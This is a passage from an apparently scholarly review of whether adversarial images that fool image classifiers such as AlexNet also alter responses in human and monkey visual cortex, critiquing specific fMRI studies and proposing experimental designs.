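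The method is also very inefficient. An AlexNet input has 227 × 227 × 3, or 154,587, values, and a random pattern points almost entirely in directions that do not affect the chosen label. Suppose the attacker keeps 100 patterns and the direction that raises "bird" stays the same throughout. The kept patterns add up to a typical change of about 29 levels per value. A gradient attack could match the useful part of that change by shifting each value by about 0.6 levels, and the useful part makes up only about 0.04% of the total squared change. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of patterns they kept or the final size of the noise, but for any plausible number, an interference image is a photograph plus random noise with a small adversarial component.

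The researchers also made a second set of interference images by gradient, which reached the wrong label with a probability above 0.99. They did not use this set in the scanner because the changes were so faint that participants would effectively have seen the same photograph twice. The conference paper and the preprint, however, describe the interference images as gradient-made. The 2021 description is more detailed and gives a reason for the choice, so it is probably the right one for the scans. If so, the experiment measured brain responses to visible, mostly random noise. It had no control images with equally strong noise not selected for its effect on AlexNet.

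### The scans

One of the three participants was the first author, and the other two did not know the purpose of the study. Each image appeared for two seconds, followed or preceded by a two-second blank, while participants looked at a central point and judged whether the image showed an animal. Each session covered half of the images, and each of its five runs showed every image in that half twice, so each image appeared ten times, compared with two in Han's experiment. Photographs, fooling images and interference images came in random order within the same run, which removes the confound between condition and run that weakened the earlier study.

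Zhang and colleagues do not report participants' answers to the animal question. They base their account of what people saw on how the images look. That is safe for the interference images, but a participant may have seen something animal-like in a fooling image.

They located V1 to V4 in each person by mapping which part of the visual field each point of cortex responds to. The fifth area, lateral occipital cortex, responds more strongly to intact objects than to scrambled ones. IT was not among the areas. The group then kept 200 measurement points per area, the ones whose surroundings gave the most consistent RDM for the photographs across two separate estimates of the responses. (These points lie on a reconstructed cortical surface, but they play the role of voxels.)

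The selection is not circular, because it used no responses to adversarial images. But it favours points that respond reliably to photographs, and interference images are nearly photographs. The same points may not respond reliably to fooling images. Correlating the two estimates of the fooling images' RDM would have shown whether they do. Without that correlation, a poor match between fooling images and photographs could partly reflect noisy measurements.

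### Results in cortex and in AlexNet

For each area, the group computed one RDM for the 40 photographs, one for the 40 fooling images and one for the 40 interference images. They then correlated the photographs' RDM with each of the other two.

In all five areas of all three participants, the photographs' RDM matched the interference images' RDM better than the fooling images' RDM. The match with interference images was significant in almost all 15 tests. The match with fooling images was significant in only four, but chance alone would produce fewer than one. The preprint, using a somewhat different test, reported just one significant match with fooling images, in V4 of the participant who was an author. The brain's responses to fooling images may therefore be arranged a little like its responses to photographs, and the experiment does not support the preprint's description of fooling images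 as almost equivalent to random noise for the brain.

In AlexNet, interference images also matched the photographs better than fooling images did through most of the network, but their match weakened towards the output. Fooling images had no detectable match in the first two layers, after which their match strengthened. By layer 7 the two were statistically indistinguishable, and at layer 8, the output, fooling images matched better. The preprint reported the same crossover, but with a p-value of 0.067 and no decline for the interference images, possibly because its network analysis used a different set of them.

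Zhang and colleagues conclude that representations in the human brain largely match perception, while AlexNet's do not. AlexNet gives a photograph and its fooling image the same label, but the researchers found no layer before the output where the fooling images matched the photographs better than the interference images did. They call this a dissociation between representation and perception.

### Perception or pixels

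The problem with the first half of this conclusion is that low-level similarity between the images predicts the entire brain result. An interference image has almost the same pixels as its photograph, so almost any visual system will represent the two sets alike, whether or not it recognises anything. The fooling images all started from one average image, so their pixels are arranged differently from those of the photographs, and the same visual system will produce a different RDM for them.

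V1, for example, shows the pattern that Zhang and colleagues attribute to perception, even though they write that low-level areas mostly reflect the physical properties of a stimulus. They had interpreted the data more cautiously in their 2018 conference paper, where they described AlexNet's layers as following the input image rather than the label. They also called the same ordering in the brain "not surprising", because interference images look much more like photographs than fooling images do.

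For people, pixel similarity and perceived similarity predicted the same order in this experiment, so the brain data could hardly have contradicted either account. For AlexNet, pixel similarity and the network's classifications predicted opposite orders, and its inner layers matched the pixel order. The five brain areas may well do the same. The order reversed at AlexNet's output, which corresponds to a person's report of what they see, but the experiment has no RDM of human reports to compare with it.

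A fairer test would change what people see in a picture without changing its pixels. Two-tone pictures, made by turning a photograph into black and white patches, allow this because they often look meaningless until the viewer has seen the original. An experimenter could scan people looking at the two-tone pictures before and after they see the originals. If a region's RDM for the two-tone pictures became more like its RDM for the photographs once people could recognise the objects, and this change was larger than in people who never saw the originals, the region's activity would be following perception.

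### How a network can share a label without sharing an RDM

AlexNet can give two images the same label without this being visible in the RDM of any earlier layer, contrary to the assumption behind the second half of the conclusion. An RDM adds up differences along every direction in which the activity varies, so directions with large variation dominate it. A classifier can rely on a direction with very little variation, which would barely affect the RDM.

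Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 varies a lot between images, and unit 2 varies very little. The classifier uses only unit 2 and labels an image "dog" if unit 2 is positive and "bird" if it is negative. Here is the activity of the two units for four photographs and their altered versions, with unit 1 first.

| Image | Photograph | Interference image | Fooling image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, +0.5 (dog) | 0, −0.5 (bird) | 7, +0.5 (dog) |
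| B | 2, −0.5 (bird) | 2, +0.5 (dog) | 2, −0.5 (bird) |
| C | 7, +0.5 (dog) | 7, −0.5 (bird) | 15, +0.5 (dog) |
| D | 15, −0.5 (bird) | 15, +0.5 (dog) | 0, −0.5 (bird) |

Unit 2 accounts for 0.7% of the variance among the photographs. The interference images keep each photograph's value on unit 1 and flip its value on unit 2, so every label is wrong. The fooling images keep each photograph's value on unit 2, so every label matches, but shuffle the values on unit 1.

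| Pair | Photographs | Interference images | Fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| BC | 5.1 | 5.1 | 13.0 |
| AC | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| CD | 8.1 | 8.1 | 15.0 |
| BD | 13.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| AD | 15.0 | 15.0 | 7.1 |

The interference images have exactly the same RDM as the photographs, with a tau-A of 1, although the classifier gets all four wrong. For the fooling images, 7 of the 15 comparisons between pairs agree with the photographs and 8 disagree, so tau-A is −0.07, although all four labels are the same. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of result in AlexNet's inner layers, but the classifier here represents the label well in unit 2.

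Something similar must be true of layer 7 in AlexNet. Each category's logit is a weighted sum of layer 7's activity, so if the network labels both a photograph and a fooling image "banana" with a probability above 0.99, layer 7's activity must already favour "banana" in both cases along the directions given by those weights. The RDM does not show this shared information. Projecting layer 7's activity onto the weights for "banana" would test whether it is there.

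The crossover at the output is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe layer 8 as the list of a thousand probabilities, in which case each photograph and each fooling image has a value near 1 for its own category and near 0 for the rest. Any two lists with different top categories have a correlation of about −0.001, so all 780 pairs of images are almost equally dissimilar. The labels therefore give the RDM hardly any structure, and a rank correlation between two such RDMs depends on how AlexNet distributes the remaining 1% of its probability.

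Trained networks often rely on low-variance directions. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard, and did so perfectly on new examples. The same kind of linear readout extracted both features from the last hidden layer, where the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. In RSA, the network looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone, although it computed both.

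In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested centred kernel alignment, a measure related to RSA, by deleting directions from the last layer of a language network, starting with those of lowest variance. The measure did not change by more than the normal difference between two training runs until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a classifier's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

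RSA is also insensitive to low-variance dimensions in brain data. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) used RSA to compare two people's responses to the same photographs. Reducing one person's data to the ten directions of highest variance barely changed the RSA correlation. Yet they found information shared between people across hundreds of directions when they used a method that examines each range of directions separately. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reports simulations in which RSA's power to detect a dimension drops sharply when the dimension has low variance.

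So the close match between photographs and interference images in visual cortex does not rule out an adversarial effect there. The noise could shift activity along a direction that matters for recognition and leave the RDM almost unchanged, as in the example. To test for this, an experimenter could train a classifier to tell dogs from birds using brain responses to photographs, then apply it to responses to dog images that AlexNet mistakes for birds. If the classifier chose "bird" more often than it did for dogs with equally strong unselected noise, the attack would have shifted the brain's response towards the same wrong category as the network's.

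### What the encoding models predicted

Each RDM comparison covers only one system. To connect AlexNet to the brain, Zhang and colleagues fitted encoding models from each AlexNet layer to each brain area. Eight layers, five areas and three participants gave 120 combinations. They trained the models only on the photographs and tested them on the adversarial images. Predictions were significant in 113 of the 120 cases for interference images, but not significant in 111 of the 120 for fooling images.

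The group takes this as evidence that AlexNet and the brain correspond when they process photographs and interference images, but not when they process fooling images. However, the models were unusually easy to fit. Each had to reproduce only 40 responses, and thousands of units were available, so the group looked for the smallest set of units that reproduced all 40 exactly. Such a model can memorise the training responses. Most of AlexNet's activity for an interference image is close to that for the photograph, so the model will predict something close to the brain's response to the photograph. The prediction succeeds if the brain also responds similarly to two nearly identical pictures. It would succeed even if AlexNet were a poor model of vision, as long as its features distinguished the 40 photographs.

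Fooling images are a much harder test because the model must extrapolate to a type of picture it wasn't trained on. All 40 photographs were used for training, so none were left to test the models' predictions for unfamiliar photographs. If the models fail on those too, their failure on fooling images is not specific to adversarial images. Holding back a quarter of the photographs would have allowed this comparison, although 40 is a small number to start with. The count of 111 nonsignificant cases also depends on the analysis. In the preprint, which used 400 points per area instead of 200, Zhang and colleagues reported 100 such cases, so 20 models did predict something about the fooling images, compared with about six expected by chance.

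The preprint also reports which AlexNet layer best predicts the response at each point in visual cortex. For interference images, early layers were the best predictors at most points, but the share of points best predicted by later layers grew from V1 to lateral occipital cortex. For fooling images, all eight layers were best about equally often in every area. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a breakdown of the usual correspondence between early layers and early cortex. But the same pattern would appear if none of the layers predicted the responses at all, because noise would then determine which layer scored best, and each would do so about an eighth of the time.

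A good encoding score would not have been conclusive either. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains (2024)* optimized artificial datasets to score as highly as possible against neural recordings. It found that a high score, even from cross-validated regression, does not guarantee that a dataset encodes the animal's task variables in the same way as the neurons.

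### What three participants can support

Zhang and colleagues used resampling to calculate their error bars and the significance of the difference between image types. They drew 80% of an area's measurement points at random, recomputed the correlations, and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on which points were drawn from these brains. It does not measure how much people differ, so a p-value below 0.0001 from this procedure applies only to the three individuals and the 40 pictures they saw.

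The spread is too narrow even as a measure of uncertainty about the points, because each sample contains 80% of them, so any two samples overlap heavily. For a simple average of independent points, this kind of resampling gives a spread half as large as the true standard error, and neighbouring points in cortex are not independent.

The agreement among all three participants is some evidence for the effect, since each participant replicates the others. If the direction of the difference were random for each person, all three would still favour interference images one time in eight. Few people would doubt this effect, though, because it would be strange if nearly identical pictures did not evoke similar activity. The small sample matters more for finer claims. In the conference paper, for example, the match between photographs and fooling images declined from lower to higher brain areas, which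 the group contrasted with the rise in AlexNet. That analysis pooled 100 voxels from each participant, so it cannot show whether the decline appears in each person.

Zhang and colleagues defended their sample size by calculating the power of a test with three people to detect an effect as large as the one they had observed. The power averaged 0.818 over the five areas, just above the conventional target of 0.8. This calculation adds no evidence, because power computed from the observed effect only restates the p-value, as Schmidt (2025) shows in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*. A result with p exactly 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and a smaller p always gives a higher figure. If three people happen to show an exaggerated effect, the calculated power will be exaggerated too. Despite the average, power was below 0.8 in V3, V4 and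 lateral occipital cortex, and by the group's own formula each of these areas needed a fourth participant.

### Explanations the experiment did not test

Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons why people and AlexNet respond differently. AlexNet learns only the probability of a category given an image, and must divide its probability among a thousand labels even when none applies. People may also judge how likely the image would be if the object were there, which would let them reject a fooling image as unlike any real banana. The group adds that brains represent uncertainty about visual input and have feedback connections that AlexNet lacks.

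These hypotheses are all reasonable, but the experiment compared one feedforward network with cortex and varied none of the proposed causes. The simplest hypothesis is the forced choice among labels. It would need no difference in visual processing, because a person who had to pick one of a thousand categories for a fooling image would also give an answer. An experimenter could test the feedback hypothesis by comparing networks that differ only in their feedback connections.

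### Comparison with the white-box experiment

The two fMRI studies agree most closely on the network results. Han and colleagues found that attacked photographs kept much of their arrangement in VGG19's convolutional layers but lost it in the fully connected ones. Zhang's group found that the match between photographs and interference images in AlexNet also declined towards the output, but stayed above chance in every layer. This difference is probably due to the target labels. Han's group pushed all 48 pictures towards "gibbon", which erases the differences between them, while Zhang's group gave each photograph its own wrong label and stopped once that label's probability passed 0.5.

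The studies' brain results conflict on the one comparison they share. Both studies correlated a region's RDM for clean photographs with its RDM for altered versions of the same photographs. Han's correlations were slightly negative, while Zhang's were clearly positive. Zhang's result is more believable because it comes from five times as many presentations of each image, in mixed runs, at points chosen for their reliability. It also suggests that Han's negative correlations reflect a problem with the measurements, since the stronger noise in Han's images might weaken a positive correlation but is unlikely to reverse one.

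The studies cannot be compared on Han's main claim, that cortex represents white-box attacks differently from random noise. Zhang's participants saw neither white-box perturbations of photographs nor unselected noise, and the group never correlated a brain RDM with a network RDM. Han's data provide no evidence about fooling images. Neither study tests the proposed correction mechanism, because neither group reported the distance between a photograph and its attacked version.

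Researchers could use Zhang's data to test whether the response pattern for a photograph lies further from that of its interference image than from its own second estimate. The photographs and their interference images appeared in the same runs, and each has two separate response estimates. The group offers the raw data to other researchers. Because the noise in the interference images is mostly random, a difference would not prove an adversarial effect, but its size in each area would show how far through visual cortex the effect of the visible noise persists.

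## What fMRI can and cannot resolve

Several obstacles would remain even if Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had run flawless experiments. The largest is that the network and the brain are not given the same test, a problem unrelated to the scanner.

### Unequal access

The network faces a white-box attack, but a person in the scanner faces at most a transfer attack, because the attacker does not know the parameters of the person's visual system. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* treats human observers this way.

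The measured gap between people and networks reflects both a difference in robustness and the attacker's access to the network's weights. Suppose an attack on network A lowers its accuracy from 80% to 0%, while the same images lower people's accuracy from 95% to 93%. The network loses 80 points and people lose 2, a gap of 78. If network B, which has the same design and training data as A but different starting weights, loses 50 points on these images, then 30 of the 78 points come from the attacker's access to A's weights. The other 48 are the gap between B and people, who both faced a transfer attack, meaning one designed for a different system.

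Even B is an imperfect baseline, because it resembles A far more than a brain does, and attacks tend to transfer better between similar networks. Many networks with varied designs would be a better baseline. If the images barely affect most of them, people's resistance to the same images needs no special explanation.

Brain activity is hard to interpret for the same reason. If cortex responds to an attacked photograph much as it does to the clean one, visual cortex may be robust, or the perturbation may have been designed for a different system. Network B's RDM for the attacked images would help distinguish these explanations, since B may also represent them much like the clean ones.

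In principle, an experimenter could attack a person more directly with a query attack, using the scanner to measure the response to each image and adjusting the next image accordingly. But the best query attacks on networks need several hundred queries with noise-free answers. At ten presentations per query and four seconds per presentation, 1,000 queries would take 11 hours of scanning. The alternative is to fit an encoding model to the person's brain data and attack that model through its gradients, roughly as researchers have done with monkey neurons. This is still a transfer attack, but the substitute model is fitted to the person being attacked.

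### Reliability

Reliability is the correlation to expect between two independent measurements of the same thing. It is 0 for pure noise and 1 for a perfect measurement. Averaging over m presentations raises it according to the Spearman-Brown formula, which *Generalized reliability based on distances* gives as

reliability = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the reliability of a single presentation. Reliability also sets the noise ceiling. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* estimates the highest correlation one could observe between two noisy quantities as the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A network responds identically every time, so its reliability is 1, and the ceiling is the square root of the brain's reliability.

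Suppose one presentation of each image gives an RDM with a reliability of 0.1, and the true correlation between the brain's RDM and the network's is 0.5.

| Presentations | Reliability of the brain's RDM | Correlation the experimenter would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Participants saw each image twice in Han's study and ten times in Zhang's. The starting value of 0.1 is only an illustration. The formula strictly applies to averaging RDMs, but most experimenters average the activity patterns before computing the RDM, which can raise reliability faster when the data are very noisy.

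A null result from two presentations is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. Differences between conditions shrink by the same factor as the correlations. If the true correlation with the network is 0.5 for clean images and 0.4 for attacked ones, the difference of 0.1 would appear as 0.04 after two presentations and 0.08 after twenty. If the measured difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.1, an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level would require about 45 participants with two presentations and about 14 with twenty.

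Reliability rises slowly with more presentations. The signal-to-noise ratio, ρ/(1 − ρ), is proportional to the number of presentations, so a reliability of 0.9 would take 81 presentations in this example. Showing 48 pictures in four versions 20 times each, at four seconds per presentation, already takes more than four hours per person.

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) can be reliable overall even when the difference between a photograph and its attacked version is lost in noise. Faces and objects evoke very different patterns, and those differences alone can make the RDM reliable. The difference between a photograph and its attacked version is much smaller, so a reader needs to know how reliably the scan measured it to interpret a null result about the attack.

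### Visibility

The size of the perturbation is also hard to choose. A change that people cannot see may affect blood oxygen too little to measure. But an experiment with visible changes no longer tests the faint ones that made adversarial images famous, and cortex may respond to the added texture whether or not it is adversarial. Participants may also notice the odd-looking pictures and pay more attention to them.

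The size of a voxel's response to an invisible perturbation is unknown. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) attacks encoding models of face, body and scene areas. It kept most of its perturbations below the level that people could detect in a pilot experiment, but it tested them on models of the brain rather than on people in a scanner, and it states that the effects of targeted noise on real voxels are unknown.

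Behavioural tests can help explain why an fMRI scan finds no difference between responses to altered images. Google DeepMind (2024) describes experiments in which people saw two altered copies of a photograph and had to say which was, for example, more "cat-like". They chose the copy altered towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels. An alteration that shifts people's choices must also change activity somewhere in the brain. If an experimenter scanned people viewing images that had already passed this test and found no difference, it would probably be because the scan was not sensitive enough.

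Experiments with visible perturbations need a control that is just as visible. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) flipped the adversarial perturbation before adding it to the photograph, a control that would suit fMRI well. Flipping preserves the size of every change and much of the texture, but the pattern no longer lines up with the object in the picture. If the original and flipped versions evoke different activity, visibility alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

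### What a voxel adds up

Guest and Love write in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* that a voxel contains roughly a million neurons and that its signal approximately sums their activity. Different patterns of activity can therefore produce the same signal, just as, in their example, 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both give 8.

An adversarial perturbation could easily disappear in such a sum. Suppose it changes the firing rate of every neuron in a voxel by 10%. If all the rates rise, the total rises by 10%. If 51% of them rise and 49% fall, the total changes by only 0.2%, and if each rate rises or falls at random, the typical change is about 0.01%. A later brain area that receives separate input from these neurons could still detect the change easily.

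Whether fMRI can pick up a pattern of neural activity depends on how neurons with similar preferences are arranged. If they cluster together, neighbouring voxels differ and the scanner can detect the pattern, but if they are intermixed, every voxel gives about the same total. The blogger Neuroskeptic describes a test of this in macaques in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* (2015). Julien Dubois and colleagues used photographs of five men and found that recordings from single neurons contained information they could not decode from fMRI patterns. According to Guest and Love's summary, the features that were hardest to decode were those for which similarly tuned neurons were poorly clustered. Nobody knows whether the neurons most affected by an adversarial perturbation cluster together.

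Guest and Love also make a more general argument that bears on adversarial images. RSA can only work in a brain area where similar images evoke similar patterns, a property they call functional smoothness. They measured how closely output similarity matched input similarity in networks with random weights, and this fell from 0.86 after one layer to 0.22 after eight. In the last layer, small changes to the input produced unrelated patterns of activity. They found a related breakdown in a trained network, Inception-v3, where a late layer represented a tiger as no more similar to a lion than to a banjo.

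An adversarial image works where a representation is not smooth, so a tiny change to the input produces a large change in the output. fMRI finds orderly similarities in human IT's responses to ordinary photographs, which shows only that the code is smooth for typical differences between images. This does not establish that IT is robust, because an attacker searches for the rare changes for which the code is not smooth. Most layers of AlexNet also represent photographs in an orderly way, even though the network is easy to fool.

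### Slow timing

Visual information reaches and spreads through cortex within a fraction of a second, but the blood-oxygen response that fMRI measures takes about ten seconds to return to baseline. The fMRI signal therefore combines the first feedforward sweep, in which signals pass from V1 to later areas, with the recurrent activity that follows, in which areas exchange signals and neurons within an area influence one another. A difference measured in V1 may have arisen there or come back from a later area. fMRI may also miss a difference in V1 that lasted a tenth of a second before feedback removed it.

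*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* shows that recurrent activity strongly shapes the fMRI signal even in the earliest visual areas, and even with ordinary pictures. In the scanner, 27 people viewed 24 photographs of objects, each shown briefly and followed by a mask, a rapid series of meaningless textures. A mask after 17 milliseconds disrupts recurrent activity but should leave the feedforward sweep intact, while a mask after 600 milliseconds leaves both intact for most of the relevant period. A classifier could identify the objects from the scans better with the late mask than with the early one, both in V1 to V3 and in lateral occipital cortex. Classifiers trained on one mask condition and tested on the other did poorly in lateral occipital cortex and no better than chance in V1 to V3.

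EEG is fast enough to follow these stages. In recordings from 31 people in the same study, the advantage of the late mask began about 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared. MEG, which measures the magnetic fields produced by neural activity, is just as fast. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* combined MEG with fMRI by comparing RDMs to estimate both when and where a representation arises.

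Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web found no completed EEG or MEG study of people viewing adversarial images. The closest is an early-stage project by Ortiz, Schmitt and de Lange (2025), described in *The Influence of Expectations on Recurrent Processing During Challenging Image Recognition*. They altered photographs of animals by attacking a robust network, using perturbations large enough to make people err too. The report gives only behavioural results, from seven participants, who were faster and more accurate with clean images. The researchers plan to record MEG later and compare responses to altered and unaltered photographs. Unless they also test non-adversarial images that are equally hard to recognise, a delayed MEG response would show that difficult images take longer to process, but not that the adversarial structure caused the delay.

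### A positive control with visible noise

Despite these limits, fMRI can detect the effect of pixel noise on object representations, at least when the noise is strong. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, scanned 11 people at 7 tesla, a stronger magnetic field than most research scanners have, and analysed the 8 with good data. Their voxels were 2 millimetres across, so each had less than a third the volume of Han's 3-millimetre voxels.

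Participants saw 16 greyscale photographs, two from each of eight categories such as bears, jeeps and teapots. Each photograph appeared clean, in pixelated noise (where every pixel varies independently) and in cloud-like noise (where neighbouring pixels vary together). Noisy images were 40% photograph and 60% noise. Each image flashed on and off for four seconds, followed by a six-second rest. Participants saw each photograph about five times per condition, and every run mixed all three conditions.

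Jang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the eight categories from brain responses to clean images, then tested it on responses to clean and noisy ones. In V1 to V4, accuracy was highest for clean images, lower for pixelated noise and lowest for cloud-like noise, and both drops were significant in each of these areas. In higher areas, accuracy did not differ significantly between clean images and those with pixelated noise. Cloud-like noise reduced accuracy relative to pixelated noise in lateral occipital cortex and in a scene-responsive area, but not in the fusiform face area.

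The noise had no significant effect on the participants' animacy judgements, which were 97.1% accurate for clean images, 98.5% for images with pixelated noise and 95.5% for images with cloud-like noise. Han's experiment used almost the same task and had a similar result. So fMRI can reveal an effect of noise that does not appear in an easy two-way judgement.

Jang and colleagues found further evidence in an RSA of all 48 images. They compared two copies of VGG19, the network that Han's group attacked. They trained one on noisy and clean images, and the other for equally long on clean images only. The noise-trained copy matched the brain better from the fourth convolutional layer onwards. Their RDM, unlike Han's and Zhang's, included distances between clean and noisy versions of the same object.

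The higher areas' apparent resistance to pixelated noise suggests that the visual system removes noise as signals pass from lower to higher areas. Jang and colleagues favour this interpretation and point out that pooling signals over larger regions would cancel noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. The fMRI evidence is only suggestive, because accuracy was lower overall in the higher areas and eight people may be too few to detect a modest drop. But the noise-trained VGG19 is a working example, since its sensitivity to pixelated noise fell from layer to layer, while that of the ordinary VGG19 rose. The network has no feedback connections, so removing noise does not require a separate correction mechanism.

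This control provides little evidence about sensitivity to faint perturbations. By the group's formula, the pixelated noise had a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels and was added to a photograph reduced to 40% of its contrast. That is equivalent to about 64 levels at full contrast. A perturbation that changes every pixel by 8 levels is eight times weaker, and one of 4 levels is sixteen times weaker. An experimenter would need to test ordinary noise at several strengths in that range to find the weakest noise the scanner can detect.

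### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses could explain why people recognise an adversarially perturbed photograph that a network mislabels. Cortex may not respond to the perturbation at all, perhaps because the eye blurs it. Early areas may respond to it and later ones remove it, as Han's group proposed. Or it may change activity all the way to inferotemporal cortex (IT), but only along directions that don't affect decisions about objects.

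Two measurements together could distinguish them. The first is the distance, in each area, between the responses to a clean photograph and to its attacked version. The second is whether the output of a classifier trained on brain responses to ordinary photographs shifts towards the category the attacker chose.

| Hypothesis | Distance in V1 and V2 | Distance in lateral occipital cortex and IT | Classifier output in later areas |
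|---|---|---|---|
| Never registered | zero | zero | no shift |
| Registered, then removed | above zero | near zero | no shift |
| Registered, but ignored by decisions | above zero | above zero | no shift |

In a fourth possible outcome, the distance stays above zero and the classifier shifts towards the attacker's category. The brain would then partly share the network's error, even if people still named the object correctly.

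Noise inflates ordinary distances, so this test needs the crossvalidated distance that Schütt and colleagues describe. The experimenter computes the difference between the clean and attacked patterns separately in two halves of the data, then multiplies the two differences voxel by voxel and sums the products. A real difference appears in both halves and gives a positive total, while noise that is independent between the halves is as likely to make the total negative as positive.

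To compare areas despite differences in signal strength, researchers can express each distance as a fraction of the average distance between responses to different photographs in the same area. If the fraction were 20% in V1 and 2% in lateral occipital cortex, the visual system would appear to have removed most of the perturbation's effect.

The hypothesis that decisions do not depend on the affected directions is the hardest to confirm, because it predicts that the classifier's output will not shift, and that can happen for other reasons. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the usual linear classifiers can miss information in more complex formats. They also warn that a classifier trained and tested on the same pictures may learn only to recognise those pictures, so it needs to be tested on new dogs and birds before anyone concludes that it reads out "dog" and "bird". Blends of two categories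 would provide a further check. If the classifier's output shifts for a picture that is 90% dog and 10% bird, but not for the attacked dog, the failure to shift is informative.

### A design that could separate them

An experimenter could start with 16 photographs and show six versions of each: clean, with an adversarial perturbation too faint to see, with a visible one, with a flipped copy of each perturbation, and with ordinary noise as a positive control. The perturbations would be optimised against several networks and then tested on other networks as well as on people, so that both tests measured transfer. Showing each of the 96 images 20 times, at four seconds per presentation, would take a little over two hours. The experimenter would mix the images within runs and split the presentations over two sessions. Training and checking the classifier would require separate scans with other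 photographs and with blends.

The flipped controls would show whether the brain responds to the adversarial structure or only to added texture. If V1 responses to an attacked photograph and its flipped control are equally far from the response to the clean one, and both distances shrink in later areas, the brain is removing noise in general. If the attacked photograph's response is further away in V1 and only this extra distance shrinks, the brain is removing something more specific to the adversarial pattern.

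Sixteen photographs are a small sample, and each has many possible adversarial versions, so the analysis must estimate how much the result would change with different pictures as well as different people. The obvious method is to resample both many times and recompute the result each time, but Schütt and colleagues show that this counts measurement noise three times. If people, pictures and noise each contribute a variance of 1, the true total is 3, but this method gives 5. Resampling only the people or only the pictures gives 2. Schütt and colleagues correct the estimate by doubling the sum of these two results and subtracting the 5: 2 × (2 + 2) − 5 = 3.

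To find out how the brain removes a perturbation, the experimenter could repeat the scans with early and late masks, which would double the scanning time. If later areas remove it by feedforward pooling, the distance between their responses to clean and attacked photographs should be small with either mask. If the removal depends on recurrent activity, an early mask should disrupt it and leave a larger distance than a late mask does. The recurrent account also predicts that in EEG or MEG recordings with the same images, the difference between clean and attacked photographs should appear in about the first tenth of a second and then fade.

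## Attacks aimed at neurons in monkey visual cortex

Researchers who record from electrodes in a monkey's brain can get much closer to a white-box attack than researchers who use a scanner. Their method has four steps.

1. Record how neurons in IT respond to hundreds or thousands of photographs.
2. Fit an encoding model to those responses, usually a pretrained network plus a weighted sum for each neuron.
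3. Follow the model's gradients to find a small change to a new photograph that should shift one neuron's response, or the pattern across several neurons, in a chosen direction.
4. Show the altered photograph to the animal and measure the real shift.

The fourth step matters because a perturbation that changes a model's prediction may do nothing to the neurons.

The method is still a transfer attack, since the fitted model only approximates the neurons. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that the neurons are robust, because the model may be poor. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the neurons' sensitivity, since an attacker with perfect knowledge of them could shift their responses at least as much.

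### Turning human faces into monkey faces

In *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues at Harvard and the National University of Singapore attacked neurons in patches of IT that respond mainly to faces. They recorded 22 neurons in one monkey, P, and fitted a model based on ResNet-101, a deep classifier that they had also trained to recognise human and monkey faces. On pictures not used in the fitting, the model's predictions correlated at 0.70 with the neurons' responses.

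The group then altered 40 photographs of human faces to minimise

L = ‖M(x) − P‖² + V(x)

M(x) is the model's predicted pattern of responses to image x, and P is the average pattern that 300 monkey faces evoked. V(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine-grained static. The perturbations came in ten strengths, with a typical change of 7 to 10 brightness levels per pixel value.

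Yuan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on neurons' responses to unaltered human and monkey faces to see which category the responses to altered human faces resembled. In monkey P, the classifiers classified 2.6% of unaltered human faces as monkeys, and 32% of the most strongly altered ones. The same altered images had a similar effect in two monkeys whose neurons were not used to fit the model, with rates of 35% and 38%.

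Image degradation does not explain the effect, since Gaussian noise of the same strength produced an error rate of only 3% in monkey P. Blending in a real monkey face produced an error rate of 7%. The attack had shifted the images from one face category to another, and classifiers that separated faces from other objects still identified 98% of the altered images as faces.

One control was an ordinary white-box attack on ResNet-101 itself, without the mapping to neurons. It caused no errors in monkey P. Its images moved only 2% of the way from human to monkey faces along the axis that best separated them, compared with 44% for the images designed for the neurons. Both attacks used the same network and the same size of perturbation, but only the attack on the neurons used a model of the brain. This is direct evidence that a brain can look more robust than it is when the attacker has less access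 to it than to the network.

The average altered face moved 44% of the distance, which left it slightly on the human side of the midpoint. The typical response was therefore ambiguous, and only some images crossed the midpoint.

The altered images had a similar effect on behaviour. Yuan and colleagues trained two other monkeys to touch one button for human faces and another for monkey faces. These animals misclassified about 5% of unaltered human faces, but chose "monkey" for 56% and 46% of the most strongly altered ones, even though each image stayed on the screen for a full second. Guessing would also give about 50%, and the group rewarded choices on altered images at random, so the monkeys may have been unsure about these faces. The human data are harder to explain by guessing. People chose "monkey" for 24% of the strongest images, compared with 2% to 6% of the control images, but only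 four of the 40 people in the analysis saw images at that strength.

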